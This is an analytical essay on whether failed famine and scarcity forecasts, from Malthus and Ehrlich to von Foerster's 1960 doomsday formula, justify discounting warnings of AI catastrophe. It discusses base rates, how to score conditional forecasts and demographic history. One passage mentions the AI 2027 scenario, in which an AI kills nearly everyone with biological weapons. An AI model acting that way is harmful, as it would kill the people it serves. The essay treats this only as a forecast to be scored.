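# Overpopulation and Resource-Collapse Forecasts as a Base Rate for AI Catastrophe

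## What the argument from failed famine and scarcity forecasts claims

Since the end of the eighteenth century, scientists and economists have repeatedly warned, sometimes naming a year, that population would outgrow the food supply or that industry would use up its raw materials. The best known is Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* forecast that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve. Famine on that scale did not occur, and writers who doubt that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe now cite his book and others like it as evidence.

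In its simplest form, the argument is that experts once predicted mass starvation by a set date and it didn't happen, so experts' current warnings that AI may kill a great many people, perhaps everyone, deserve a low probability. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) makes roughly this argument. It sets quotations from Ehrlich beside quotations from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone on Earth, and concludes that Yudkowsky will prove as wrong as Ehrlich. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) makes a similar comparison. It opens with older warnings from Ehrlich and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg alongside a statement by Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, that people building AI believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. Scott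 Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and considers the argument a plain fallacy, summarized it in 2024 as the claim that because somebody once worried about something that didn't happen, AI catastrophe won't happen either.

The historical half of this argument is mostly right. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), an opinion piece that uses figures from Our World in Data, puts deaths in large famines (those that killed more than 100,000 people) at 29.7 million in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s. Adjusted for population growth, that is a fall of about 99 per cent. Starting from the 1960s makes the fall look larger, because that decade's total includes much of China's famine of 1959–61, but the following decades did not match Ehrlich's description whichever baseline is used. The dispute is over what can be inferred from this history about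 AI.

### Reference classes and base rates

In forecasting, a reference class is a set of past cases judged similar enough to a new case for their outcomes to inform a forecast about it. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the event in question happened.

Suppose the smoke alarm in a block of flats has gone off twenty times, and one of those times there was a fire. If the reference class is all twenty alarms, the base rate of fire is 5 per cent, and a resident who hears the alarm again can start from that figure before looking for other evidence. But suppose the new alarm sounds at three in the morning, when nobody is cooking. Only two of the earlier alarms came at night, and one of them was the fire, so the night alarms give a base rate of 50 per cent. They resemble the new alarm more closely, but two events are very little evidence. The resident can't work out from the arithmetic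 which class to use, a difficulty statisticians call the reference class problem.

People who argue from failed forecasts put warnings about AI in the same class as past warnings of famine and scarcity, and they claim that the share of those past warnings that came true is at or near zero. This base rate can mislead if AI belongs in a different class, if someone counted only the warnings that came to nothing, or if someone miscounted the outcomes.

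### Dated forecasts, conditional forecasts and scenarios

Counting forecasts properly requires knowing what each forecaster claimed. A dated forecast can be scored because it claims that a stated event will happen by a stated time. Ehrlich made one in a 1967 magazine article, which the *Washington Post* reprinted the following March. He wrote that the world would undergo vast famines "sometime between 1970 and 1985", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), so anyone could check the forecast in 1986. He also made the claim unconditional. Edgy Optimist's *False Prophets of Doom* quotes a passage from his book saying that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". The forecast as he worded it would therefore have been wrong even if a crash programme had prevented the famines.

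A conditional forecast is a claim that an event will happen if present trends or policies continue. Physics Today's *No uncertain terms* notes that today's political debates can affect the course of an epidemic but not whether it snows tomorrow, so a projection of Covid cases holds only under the behaviour it assumes. A conditional forecast should therefore be scored only if its condition is met. *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, from the forecasting website Metaculus, gives the example of whether Alphabet's market value will drop below $1 trillion. Users answer once assuming that Bing reaches 5 per cent of the search engine market and once assuming that it does not. If Bing falls short, Metaculus scores only the second answer.

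People who compile lists of failed predictions often don't check whether a forecast's condition was met. The Issues & Insights editorial quotes President Jimmy Carter's 1977 warning that "we could use up all the proven reserves of oil" by the end of the next decade. It omits the start of his sentence, which made the warning conditional on world consumption continuing to rise by 5 per cent a year, as it had in the past. Consumption did not keep rising at that rate, so under the Metaculus rule his warning counts as neither a hit nor a miss. But present trends almost never continue exactly, so under this rule a forecaster who attaches a vague enough condition can never be marked wrong.

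Scenarios are even harder to score against outcomes. *AR6 SYR Annex I*, a glossary from the UN's climate panel (the IPCC), defines a scenario as a plausible and internally consistent description of how the future may develop, and notes that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". In the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the difference is that a scenario has no likelihood attached. A different outcome therefore does not refute a scenario, although a reader can still ask whether its assumptions were reasonable. Under the IPCC's *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, however, a projection becomes a forecast as soon as someone labels it "most likely".

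*AI 2027*, a narrative that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with Alexander among its co-authors, is hard to classify as either a forecast or a scenario. In one of its two endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, treats it as a forecast and points out that its authors called 2027 their modal, or single most likely, year at the time of publication, with medians somewhat later. By the IPCC's test, that label makes at least the timing a forecast. It does not make every event in the story one, so a reader in 2031 would have to separate the parts the authors thought likely from the parts they wrote to make a possibility vivid. The fair procedure is to classify a claim by its original wording, so that forecasters can't relabel a failed forecast as a scenario and critics can't treat a scenario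 as a forecast in order to refute it.

Many warnings about AI are stated as probabilities. Anthropic's head of alignment science, who works on keeping AI systems to their designers' intentions, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the figure is not based on data. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, complains that if nothing happens, the people who said 10 per cent can claim they were 90 per cent right. He has a point that one outcome can settle little. If the true chance of extinction over the decade is 1 per cent, survival has a probability of 0.99; if it is 10 per cent, survival has a probability of 0.90. The ratio is 1.1, so ten safe years would barely favour the lower estimate. Ehrlich said what "will" happen, so events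 could refute him in a way that they can refute few of today's forecasters.

### Failed, averted, unresolved

A forecast disaster may fail to happen because people acted on the warning. In the smoke alarm example, a neighbour might have heard the alarm on four of the nineteen occasions without a fire and taken a smouldering pan off the stove. A log of fires would look the same either way. Yet those four alarms would have been useful, and a resident who counted them as false would learn to ignore the alarm. Psychologists call this mistake the preparedness paradox: people prepare for a disaster, little damage follows, and onlookers decide that the danger was never serious.

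When a predicted event does not happen, the forecast needs one of three verdicts, each of which depends on what would have happened if nobody had issued the warning.

A forecast *failed* if the predicted event did not happen by the forecast date and would not have happened even without the warning. To show this, an assessor needs a record that the event did not happen and an explanation that does not depend on the warning. The most useful evidence is chronological. If the research, investment or change in behaviour that prevented the event began before the warning, or if people undertook it because prices rose, the warning made little difference.

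A forecast counts as *averted* if the event did not happen but probably would have if people had not acted on the warning. Showing this requires a traceable link from the warning to a decision, such as officials who gave it as their reason, and action early enough and large enough to make the difference. Places that ignored the warning, if there are any, offer a useful comparison. A forecaster's good intentions are not evidence that a forecast was averted. Population Connection, an advocacy group that Ehrlich helped to found, reports his defence that he meant his warnings to prevent horrific outcomes. It also reports his explanation that the Green Revolution, the spread from the 1960s of high-yielding wheat and rice grown with fertiliser and irrigation, raised harvests in a way he could not have foreseen. This explanation undercuts his defence, because if new crops that owed nothing to his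 book fed people, the forecast counts as *failed*, however sincerely he hoped to be proved wrong.

The remaining verdict, *unresolved*, applies to forecasts whose period has not ended and forecasts that the evidence cannot settle. An assessor should be able to name the date still to come, or the part of the counterfactual on which competent historians disagree. A forecast that missed its date is not unresolved just because the event might still happen. Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth* reports critics' view that some of Ehrlich's predictions "may have been premature or wrong", and Pessimists Archive describes him as believing that he was wrong only about the dates. But the date is part of a dated forecast, so anyone who moves it has made a new forecast, and the original must still be judged.

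Before counting a forecast as failed, an assessor has to define the event it predicted. *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes Away*, an unusually sympathetic obituary, accuses his critics of ignoring famines in Ethiopia, Cambodia, Yemen and elsewhere, as well as the more than 300 million young children who have died of malnutrition since the book came out. Edgy Optimist grants that famines continued but denies that a worldwide shortfall of food caused any of them. The two accounts largely agree on the facts. If the event is hundreds of millions of hunger-related deaths over half a century, something like it happened. But Ehrlich forecast that hunger would suddenly worsen within years as population overtook food supply, and chronic malnutrition was killing children long before 1968. This second reading is closer to his words, and the event it describes did not happen.

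### The cases

The main forecasts, with the type of claim in brackets, are these:

- **1798:** Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argues that population tends to outgrow food (a general tendency, undated).
- **1865:** the economist William Stanley Jevons warns that Britain cannot keep growing on cheap coal (conditional).
- **1898:** the chemist William Crookes foresees a shortage of wheat within decades unless chemists find a new source of fertiliser (conditional).
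- **1956:** the geologist M. King Hubbert forecasts a peak in United States oil production by about 1970 (dated).
- **1960:** Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues publish a formula that makes world population infinite in November 2026 (dated, if past growth continues).
- **1967:** the brothers William and Paul Paddock forecast famine by 1975, with India beyond help (dated).
- **1968:** Ehrlich publishes *The Population Bomb* (dated).
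- **1972:** *The Limits to Growth* presents computer runs of the world economy, many of which end in collapse (scenarios).
- **1980:** Ehrlich and two colleagues bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals will cost more by 1990 (dated).
- **Late 1990s and 2000s:** petroleum geologists forecast an imminent peak in world oil production (dated).

Many of the predictions on the list are conditional or undated, so counting all ten as failures requires several decisions about how to score them.

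### Why critics of AI warnings choose these cases

Religious prophecies of the end of the world are far more numerous than forecasts of famine and scarcity, but a scientist can dismiss them. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) separates Christian millenarian movements, which expected Christ to transform the world, from modern predictions that technology will wreck it. Forecasts of famine and scarcity belong with the modern predictions. The forecasters cited harvests, birth rates and ore deposits, much as people worried about AI cite trends in computing.

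Others also had reason to trust these forecasters. Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) records that Ehrlich held a named chair in population studies, and Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) ranks him among the most influential scientists of the twentieth century. His standing has outlasted the forecasts. In December 2026, Demsas's *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) objected to a eulogy in a leading scientific journal that called him a "visionary". He is therefore a strong example for anyone arguing that expertise does not guarantee accurate forecasts.

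Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, argues that computers gave prophets of doom an "illusory objectivity through charts, numbers, and simulations". He finds the same reasoning in Ehrlich's rough calculations, in World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, and in *AI 2027*, namely that a quantity is growing exponentially and disaster will follow if nothing stops it. A historian makes a similar complaint about Malthus in ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), arguing that he saw the rapid population growth that comes when death rates fall before birth rates do, and mistook a phase that societies pass through once for a permanent condition. Shared reasoning makes the comparison stronger than a shared mood would, but it cannot show that the growth in AI's abilities will level off as population growth has.

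Finally, governments listened. Joseph Tydings, a United States senator, praised Ehrlich's article the day after the *Washington Post* printed it. Pessimists Archive goes much further and presents forced sterilisation in India and China's one-child policy as results of his ideas. Dorling writes more cautiously that Ehrlich's emphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies. Even on this weaker claim, critics of AI warnings can also cite the cases to show that a false alarm may do great harm when a state acts on it. That point is about policy and holds whatever the probability of catastrophe. Jevons had expertise and figures too, but by Palladium's account the "coal question" made almost no impression on the public, and it comes up less often.

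Nearly all the failed forecasts concern mass death, shortage or economic decline, while the AI warnings that critics compare them with, such as those of Coxon and Yudkowsky, concern human extinction. Issues & Insights quotes Ehrlich in 1970 expecting 100 to 200 million people to starve each year for ten years. That comes to between one and two billion deaths, or roughly 30 to 57 per cent of the 3.5 billion people then alive, which would have been unprecedented but would have left more than a billion survivors. His remark that "the end" would come within fifteen years, which Pessimists Archive puts at the head of its comparison, is a rare exception. Alexander makes this distinction between mass death and extinction in reply to the idea that the old forecasts belong to a long line of failed doomsdays. He adds that predictions of mass death have sometimes come true, and his examples include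 the Second World War and AIDS. A record of past disasters can therefore supply a base rate for mass death, but its rate for human extinction will always be zero, because nobody would be left to record an extinction.

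## Malthus's theory of population and why birth rates escaped it

Thomas Malthus published the first edition of his *Essay* anonymously in 1798, in reply to William Godwin and other writers who believed society could be perfected. He argued that population growth would always prevent this. The second edition, published in 1803, was so much longer that he called it a new work. He kept revising it until the sixth edition in 1826, but its central arithmetic changed little.

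### Doubling against equal additions

Malthus, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, took his rate of population growth from observation. Settlers in the northern American colonies had plenty of land and married young, and for a century and a half their population had repeatedly doubled in less than 25 years. He knew of faster rates, including doubling in 15 years in the back settlements, but chose the slowest to avoid being accused of exaggerating. Doubling every 25 years is growth of about 2.8 per cent a year.

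Malthus had no comparable record for food. He reasoned that once farmers occupy all the fertile land, they can grow more only by improving it, and that each improvement adds less than the one before. He then assumed that every 25 years farmers could increase production by as much as the land produced in his day, though he considered this far too generous.

The sixth edition starts with 11 million people in Britain and just enough food for them. Every 25 years the population doubles, while the food supply grows by enough to feed another 11 million. Food still matches population after the first 25 years, but after a century there are 176 million people and food for 55 million, which leaves 121 million with nothing to eat.

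Malthus repeated the exercise for the whole world, where emigration offers no relief, starting with a population of one billion. That is close to modern estimates for 1800, so we can date his series from that year and compare it with the actual population.

| Year | Population if unchecked (billions) | People the food could support (billions) | Actual population (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
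| 1800 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1825 | 2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 1850 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 1875 | 8 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 1900 | 16 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 1925 | 32 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 1950 | 64 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 1975 | 128 | 8 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 256 | 9 | 6.2 |

Malthus calculated that if nothing held population down, the ratio of people to food would be 256 to 9 after two centuries. He used the ratio to show how strong the constant checks on population must be. He did not expect it to occur, because people cannot outgrow their food supply for long. Most of the *Essay* is about what those checks are.

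### Positive and preventive checks

Malthus called anything that shortens life a positive check. His list includes famine, war, plague, unhealthy trades, severe labour, large towns and the bad nursing of children. A preventive check lowers births, mainly because people put off marriage. He wrote that lack of food is the ultimate limit but "never the immediate check, except in cases of actual famine". In ordinary years scarcity works through disease and delayed marriage, so a society can be under Malthusian pressure without anyone visibly starving.

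He also thought the two kinds of check vary inversely. Where many people marry late, fewer need to die early to keep the population steady. A country could therefore be fairly comfortable and still fit the theory.

In 1798 Malthus held that every check on population growth came down to misery or vice, which left almost no room for improvement. The 1803 edition added moral restraint, by which he meant postponing marriage and remaining chaste until then. He wrote in the new preface that he had tried to "soften some of the harshest conclusions" of the first version. He regarded contraception as a vice rather than a form of moral restraint, although couples would later use it to limit births as he had hoped late marriage would.

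### Why higher wages were not supposed to last

The theory implies that a society's wages keep returning to an equilibrium. Malthus gave the example of a country that has enough food for 11 million people but whose population has grown to 11.5 million. The same food has to feed more people, so its price rises, while competition for work drives wages down. Poor couples delay marriage, which slows population growth. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to clear and manure more land. Food supply catches up, couples marry earlier again, and the cycle restarts.

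Economists now express this as two relationships. More people on a fixed amount of land means lower wages, because each additional worker adds less to the harvest. Higher wages mean more births and fewer deaths, and so more people. Together these push wages toward an equilibrium at which births equal deaths. If someone invents a better plough, wages rise, the population grows, and wages sink back to where they began. The country ends up with more people who are no better off, a result later writers called the iron law of wages. A plague makes the survivors richer until their descendants fill the land again.

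### How well England before 1800 fits

England has unusually long records of wages and population. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) used them in *When Did Growth Begin?* to estimate both relationships from 1250 onwards. Their wage series covers unskilled building workers. Their population figures come from reconstructions for the period from 1540 onwards, and from more limited evidence from manors and villages before that.

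The link from population to wages comes out strongly. Between 1300 and 1450 repeated plagues, including the Black Death of 1348, halved the population, and real wages rose substantially. As the population recovered over the next century and a half, wages fell, and by 1630 England had almost exactly the combination of wages and population it had had in 1300. In the simplest version of the model, the wage is

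W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

where A is productivity, Z is the fixed quantity of land, L is the number of workers and α measures how sharply crowding lowers pay. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α by comparing the 1340s with the 1360s. They skipped the 1350s because Parliament had passed a law in 1351 to hold wages at their level before the plague. The result was 0.70, which means that halving the workforce multiplies wages by 2^0.7, or about 1.6.

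The link from wages back to population is much weaker. Bouscasse and colleagues found that a doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, whereas Malthus's unchecked population grows by 32 per cent per decade. If plague leaves the population 10 per cent below its resting level, wages rise by about 7 per cent, which speeds up growth by only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points per decade. At that pace, it takes between 115 and 230 years to close half the gap. The earlier estimates they cite for this range from 107 to 431 years.

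Historians disagree about what follows from this. If the pull back to equilibrium takes centuries, wages can stay well above subsistence for many generations, and the iron law is a poor guide to any one lifetime. ACOUP makes the same point about the ancient world, where an invasion, an epidemic or a new technique usually arrived before a society reached its ceiling, and adds that world population has risen more or less continuously since farming began. The blog also gives a reason to doubt that the great plagues were Malthusian checks, since they owed more to trade routes and unfamiliar germs than to hunger. The English data can't settle that, because Bouscasse and colleagues treat the Black Death as a shock from outside the economy. Their results show how the fall in population affected wages, but not whether low wages caused the fall.

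Economic historians also disagree about when the stagnation ended. Gregory Clark's figures imply that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Robert Allen estimated that farm productivity was 162 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1500. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate a rise of 95 per cent for the whole economy. They find no growth before 1600, about 2 per cent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 per cent per decade from 1810 to 1860. With α at 0.70 and productivity growing by 2 per cent per decade, wages fall if the population grows faster than about 3 per cent per decade. England's population was growing at more than twice that rate in the later eighteenth century, and real wages slipped slightly between 1730 and 1800, so Malthus described the England of his time fairly accurately.

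### The demographic transition

England and its neighbours were by then entering the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones, with rapid population growth in between. Sweden's national registers, kept since 1749, show each stage clearly.

Before the transition, birth and death rates are both high and the population grows slowly. In the first decade of the nineteenth century, Sweden had about 31 births and 28 deaths a year for every thousand people. Then the death rate falls while the birth rate stays about the same. By the 1870s Sweden's death rate was about 18 and its birth rate still about 30, so the population was growing by 1.2 per cent a year before emigration. In the next stage the birth rate falls too. By the 1930s Sweden's was about 14, and its death rate was about 12. Today both rates are close to 9, and without immigration the population would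 hardly grow.

Malthus's theory gives no reason to expect the fall in births. Sweden's birth rate halved between the 1870s and the 1930s, while wages rose a great deal. On his account, higher wages should have led couples to marry earlier and have larger families. Other countries have since gone through the same stages, and many that started late have gone through them faster.

### Why parents had fewer children

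Demographers have several explanations, and each fits some countries better than others.

One explanation for falling birth rates is that more children survived. Parents who expect to bury some of their children may have six to raise three, so they need fewer births when fewer children die. This accounts for only part of the fall, because parents who still wanted three surviving children would not stop at one or two. The timing doesn't always fit either. In France, births began to fall in the late eighteenth century, when child mortality was still very high.

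Another is schooling. Where education raises earnings, parents have a reason to have fewer children and spend more on each. The Penn Gazette's *Demographic Winter Is Coming* describes how the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and co-authors modeled this tradeoff and found a strong relationship between falling fertility and rising educational attainment. The causation may run partly the other way, since a couple with two children can afford more schooling for each than a couple with six. Malthus came close to this idea when he wrote that one worry that makes a man hesitate to marry is whether he can give his children the education he received. But Malthus didn't expect this worry to grow as people became richer.

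Higher wages for women can also reduce births, because the family loses more pay when a woman spends time raising a child. Yet fertility in Iran fell from more than six children per woman in the early 1980s to about two in the 2000s, while fewer than one woman in five had or sought paid work.

Contraception made small families easier to achieve, but it explains less about why people wanted them. Sweden's birth rate halved decades before the pill, through withdrawal, condoms, abstinence and abortion. Researchers disagree about how much family planning programmes hastened the later declines in poorer countries.

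Recent data have made all four explanations look less complete. *Terra Incognita* (2026), a paper by Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick (quoted at length in Sawyer 2026, *8/10/26*), uses data on 236 countries and territories since 1950. Fertility is trending downward in 219 of them, and none of these declines is levelling off. The recent fall is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. This is hard to explain with theories that rely mainly on schooling and women's pay, though those theories may still be right about earlier declines. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conclude that no commonly cited mechanism fits. They conjecture that modern life in general makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none, but this is difficult to test because "modernity" covers so much.

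### Which premise broke

The usual explanation for why Malthus's forecast failed is that farmers grew far more food than he thought possible, and this is true of the twentieth century. His series adds food for another one billion people every 25 years, an increase he considered more than any effort could achieve. Between 1975 and 2000 farmers added more than twice that much, since the world's population rose by about two billion and the average diet improved.

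But food output alone could not have refuted him, because his argument depends only on an unchecked population being able to grow faster than its food, not on the arithmetic series. Even if harvests had grown by an extraordinary 2 per cent every year for two centuries, they would have increased 52-fold, while an unchecked population, doubling every 25 years, would have increased 256-fold. In the table, actual population is below even Malthus's food series at every date since 1800, because it never came near that rate of doubling for long.

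Malthus's more important assumption was that prosperity would lead to earlier marriages and more children until scarcity returned. But for most of the past 150 years, richer countries have had lower birth rates, and birth rates have fallen as countries grew richer. That pattern may not last. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the richest countries to end up with the highest fertility, which would again link wealth with more children, as Malthus assumed. But they forecast that even those countries would have too few births to replace their populations.

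### World population now

World population growth peaked at about 2.1 per cent a year in the late 1960s, a rate that doubles a population in 33 years but is well below Malthus's 2.8 per cent. Several of the most alarming forecasts date from the years around that peak, including von Foerster's 1960 formula. Growth had fallen to about 1.8 per cent by the late 1980s and 1.3 per cent around 2000, and is now a little under 0.9 per cent.

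The United Nations (2024) summarized its newest full set of projections, in which the world population rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. Growth up to the peak would average less than 0.4 per cent a year. Malthus's food series, extended to 2085, would support more than 12 billion people on the diet of 1800.

Demographers' expectations have changed quickly. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80 per cent probability that population will peak this century, up from about 30 per cent in the projections of a decade earlier. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the peak much sooner, at 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They estimate that women worldwide now have about 2.2 children each or fewer, roughly the number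 needed to replace the population. The difference between their peak and the UN's 10.3 billion depends largely on whether fertility stops falling, and the UN's projections have lately been too high.

### What can be scored

Malthus gave no date for a famine or a collapse, because he thought the checks on population were already operating and always had been. His ratio of 256 to 9 between population and food is not a forecast either, since his point was that population could never outgrow food by that much.

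Some of Malthus's claims about the future can still be tested. He wrote that population pressure tends "to prevent any great permanent melioration" in the condition of the poor. The 1798 version offers no acceptable way to escape that pressure, so the claim amounts to a prediction that the poor would stay poor, which proved false.

The 1803 version is closer to a conditional forecast that the poor will stay poor unless people limit births. In most countries people eventually did, so a defender can say that the forecast no longer applied and that small families are the preventive check at work. England provides a test from before births fell. Between 1800 and 1860 its population more than doubled and its birth rate stayed high, yet real wages rose sharply. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the growth in output to coal and steam, which made land less important to production. Sixty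 years is short compared with a half-life of more than a century, so this doesn't refute the theory by itself, but wages moved opposite to its prediction for the whole period.

None of this means that the *Essay* prevented the outcome it forecast. French couples were having fewer children before Malthus published it, and English wages rose without births falling. Campaigners who took his name promoted contraception from the 1870s, but birth rates fell in many places they barely reached.

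The best defence of Malthus is that his theory explained the past. For at least three centuries before 1600, English wages responded to population changes as his theory predicts, and it still accounts for the low wages of his own day. Even then, its weakest part was the claim that prosperity quickly increases population. The *Essay* therefore combines a good partial account of farming societies with a failed prediction about living standards. It does not belong on a list of famine forecasts that missed their dates.

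## The 1960 formula that put infinite population in November 2026

Malthus thought that crowding eventually slows population growth. A paper published in *Science* in November 1960 assumed the opposite, that people multiply faster the more of them there are. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, wrote it with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Its title, *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, gives the date on which the world's population becomes infinite according to their formula.

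### Deriving the formula

Biologists who model fruit flies in a milk bottle usually assume that growth slows as the bottle fills, because the flies compete for food. Von Foerster and his co-authors accepted this for creatures that cannot communicate. They argued that people, who can communicate, can form coalitions against nature, so a larger population may be better at protecting and feeding itself. In *News just in*, the mathematician Hart (2026) explains the difference from Malthus by noting that people can think, unlike bacteria in a dish.

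The paper expresses this by letting growth per person rise with numbers:

a = a0 × N^(1/k)

Here N is the number of people, a is births minus deaths per person per year, and a0 and k are constants to estimate from data. The population grows by a × N each year, so

dN/dt = a0 × N^(1 + 1/k)

Dividing both sides by N^(1 + 1/k) and integrating gives

N = K / (t0 − t)^k

where t is the date, K equals (k/a0)^k, and t0 depends on the starting population. As t approaches t0, the denominator shrinks to zero and N grows without limit.

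The formula gives an infinite population on a particular date because each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. Suppose k is exactly 1 and 64 years remain. The population doubles in the first 32 years, again in the next 16, and again in the next 8. Since 32 + 16 + 8 + … never exceeds 64, infinitely many doublings fit into 64 years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Malthus's unchecked population grows exponentially, doubling every 25 years, so it never becomes infinite.

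The paper's equation 8 gives the doubling time as (1 − 2^(−1/k)) × (t0 − t). With the paper's estimate of 0.99 for k, the doubling time is about half (0.503) of the years remaining until t0. The paper instead prints a coefficient of 0.445, which does not follow from the equation. This error shortens the doubling time in 1960 from 34 years to 30, the figure Shendruk (2026) gives for that year in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. The error matters little for later dates, since either coefficient gives a doubling time of about five years in 2016 and about five months at the end of 2025.

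### The fit and what it predicted

Von Foerster and his co-authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found the constants that fitted them best:

- K = 1.79 × 10^11
- k = 0.99
- t0 = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years

The formula typically differed from the population estimates by about 7 per cent. A k so close to 1 means growth per person was almost proportional to population. The authors added that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

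The formula fits the distant past less well by modern estimates. It puts about 95 million people on Earth in AD 1, while those estimates range from about 170 million to 400 million. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth became hyperbolic only around 1700. His curve reaches infinity in 2030, so the original date was reasonable for the period that does fit. But by 1960 that period had lasted about 260 years, not the two millennia mentioned in the 1960 paper's subtitle.

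The predictions after 1960 are easy to compute and to set beside United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

### Why the totals looked right until the 1990s

The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. This is consistent with the population figures, which were above the formula's predictions until about 1994 and then fell below them. In 1987, for example, the formula gave 4.7 billion, and the actual figure was about 5 billion. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*, a bibliography, lists a 1975 article in *Science* called *Is Doomsday on Target?* and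 his own 1987 article, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*.

But growth had already stopped following the formula, which requires the rate to keep rising, from 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 2.5 per cent in the late 1980s and 3.7 per cent in 2000. The actual rate peaked in the late 1960s and had fallen to 1.8 per cent by the late 1980s. Bradshaw (2026) dates the break even earlier, finding that the tendency of growth rates to rise with population broke down during the 1950s and that a new phase had begun by 1962.

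The totals stayed close to the formula's predictions for another thirty years because two errors offset each other. In the 1960s the population grew faster than the formula required, which put it above the curve. From the mid-1970s it grew more slowly, and the curve took about two decades to catch up. Anyone who checked only the totals in 1987 would have thought the theory was doing well, but checking the growth rate would have revealed the problem much sooner.

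Growth slowed because people chose to have smaller families. This change is so widespread that, in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) worries about too few births. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for this choice. The formula doesn't, but the paper's final section urges people to have smaller families.

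The curve would have failed even if families had stayed large. By 1997 the world's population would have had to double every 15 years, a rate Malthus reported for the back settlements of North America. By 2007 it would have had to grow by 5 per cent a year. Even with no deaths, that would take 50 births a year for every thousand people, about the highest rate in any country in 1960.

### What the authors meant

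According to the paper's subtitle, population will approach infinity at this date "if it grows as it has grown" over the previous two thousand years. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, published in November 1960, listed further conditions, including that humanity avoids nuclear war and finds an unlimited supply of food.

The exact day was a joke. As Cohen pointed out to Gibbs, 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and a margin of error of 5.5 years either way is far too wide to single out a Friday. Other passages are plainly playful. Von Foerster and his co-authors ran the formula backwards to find when there was only one human being, a "hypothetical Adam", and got 200 billion years ago. Astronomers then put the age of the universe at about 24 billion years.

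MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found in von Foerster's papers that he had trained as a magician, and that an early version had humanity "choke" on the predicted day. He and his co-authors changed this to being squeezed. Under their formula, each person would still have a square metre of land until about eleven hours before the population became infinite.

Yet von Foerster treated the paper as serious in public. He defended it against critical letters, and MacEachern found that he wrote a withering reply to one letter before learning that it, too, was a joke. The authors also did not attach the condition to every sentence. They wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", which reads as a forecast.

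They judged that two thousand years of history supported those who trusted technology to feed any number of people over those who expected growth to exhaust natural resources. They expected their great-great-grandchildren to have enough food but no room to stand. They concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up for at least three more generations, which they counted as about 20 years each, so the forecast ran to around 2020.

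The paper ends with its serious argument, that people now shape their own surroundings and so need not wait for famine or disease to stop population growth. They could set up a control mechanism, which the paper calls a "peoplo-stat" by analogy with a thermostat, and hold the population steady at any level they liked. In 1960 that meant halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. The paper mentions legislation and heavy taxes on larger families as measures others had suggested, without saying which the authors would accept.

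According to MacEachern's archival work, a housewife in Nova Scotia wrote to von Foerster in November 1960 that if women could have only the children they wanted, overpopulation would soon take care of itself. He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly and would use what influence he had. MacEachern does not think the exchange settles what the paper meant, but it suggests that von Foerster preferred choice to compulsion.

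### How readers took it

*Science* printed two batches of letters about the formula in 1961. Demographers had reason to object to it, because von Foerster's formula uses only the total population and ignores age and sex. They normally apply assumed birth and death rates to each age group in turn, and with that method no population can grow faster than women can bear children.

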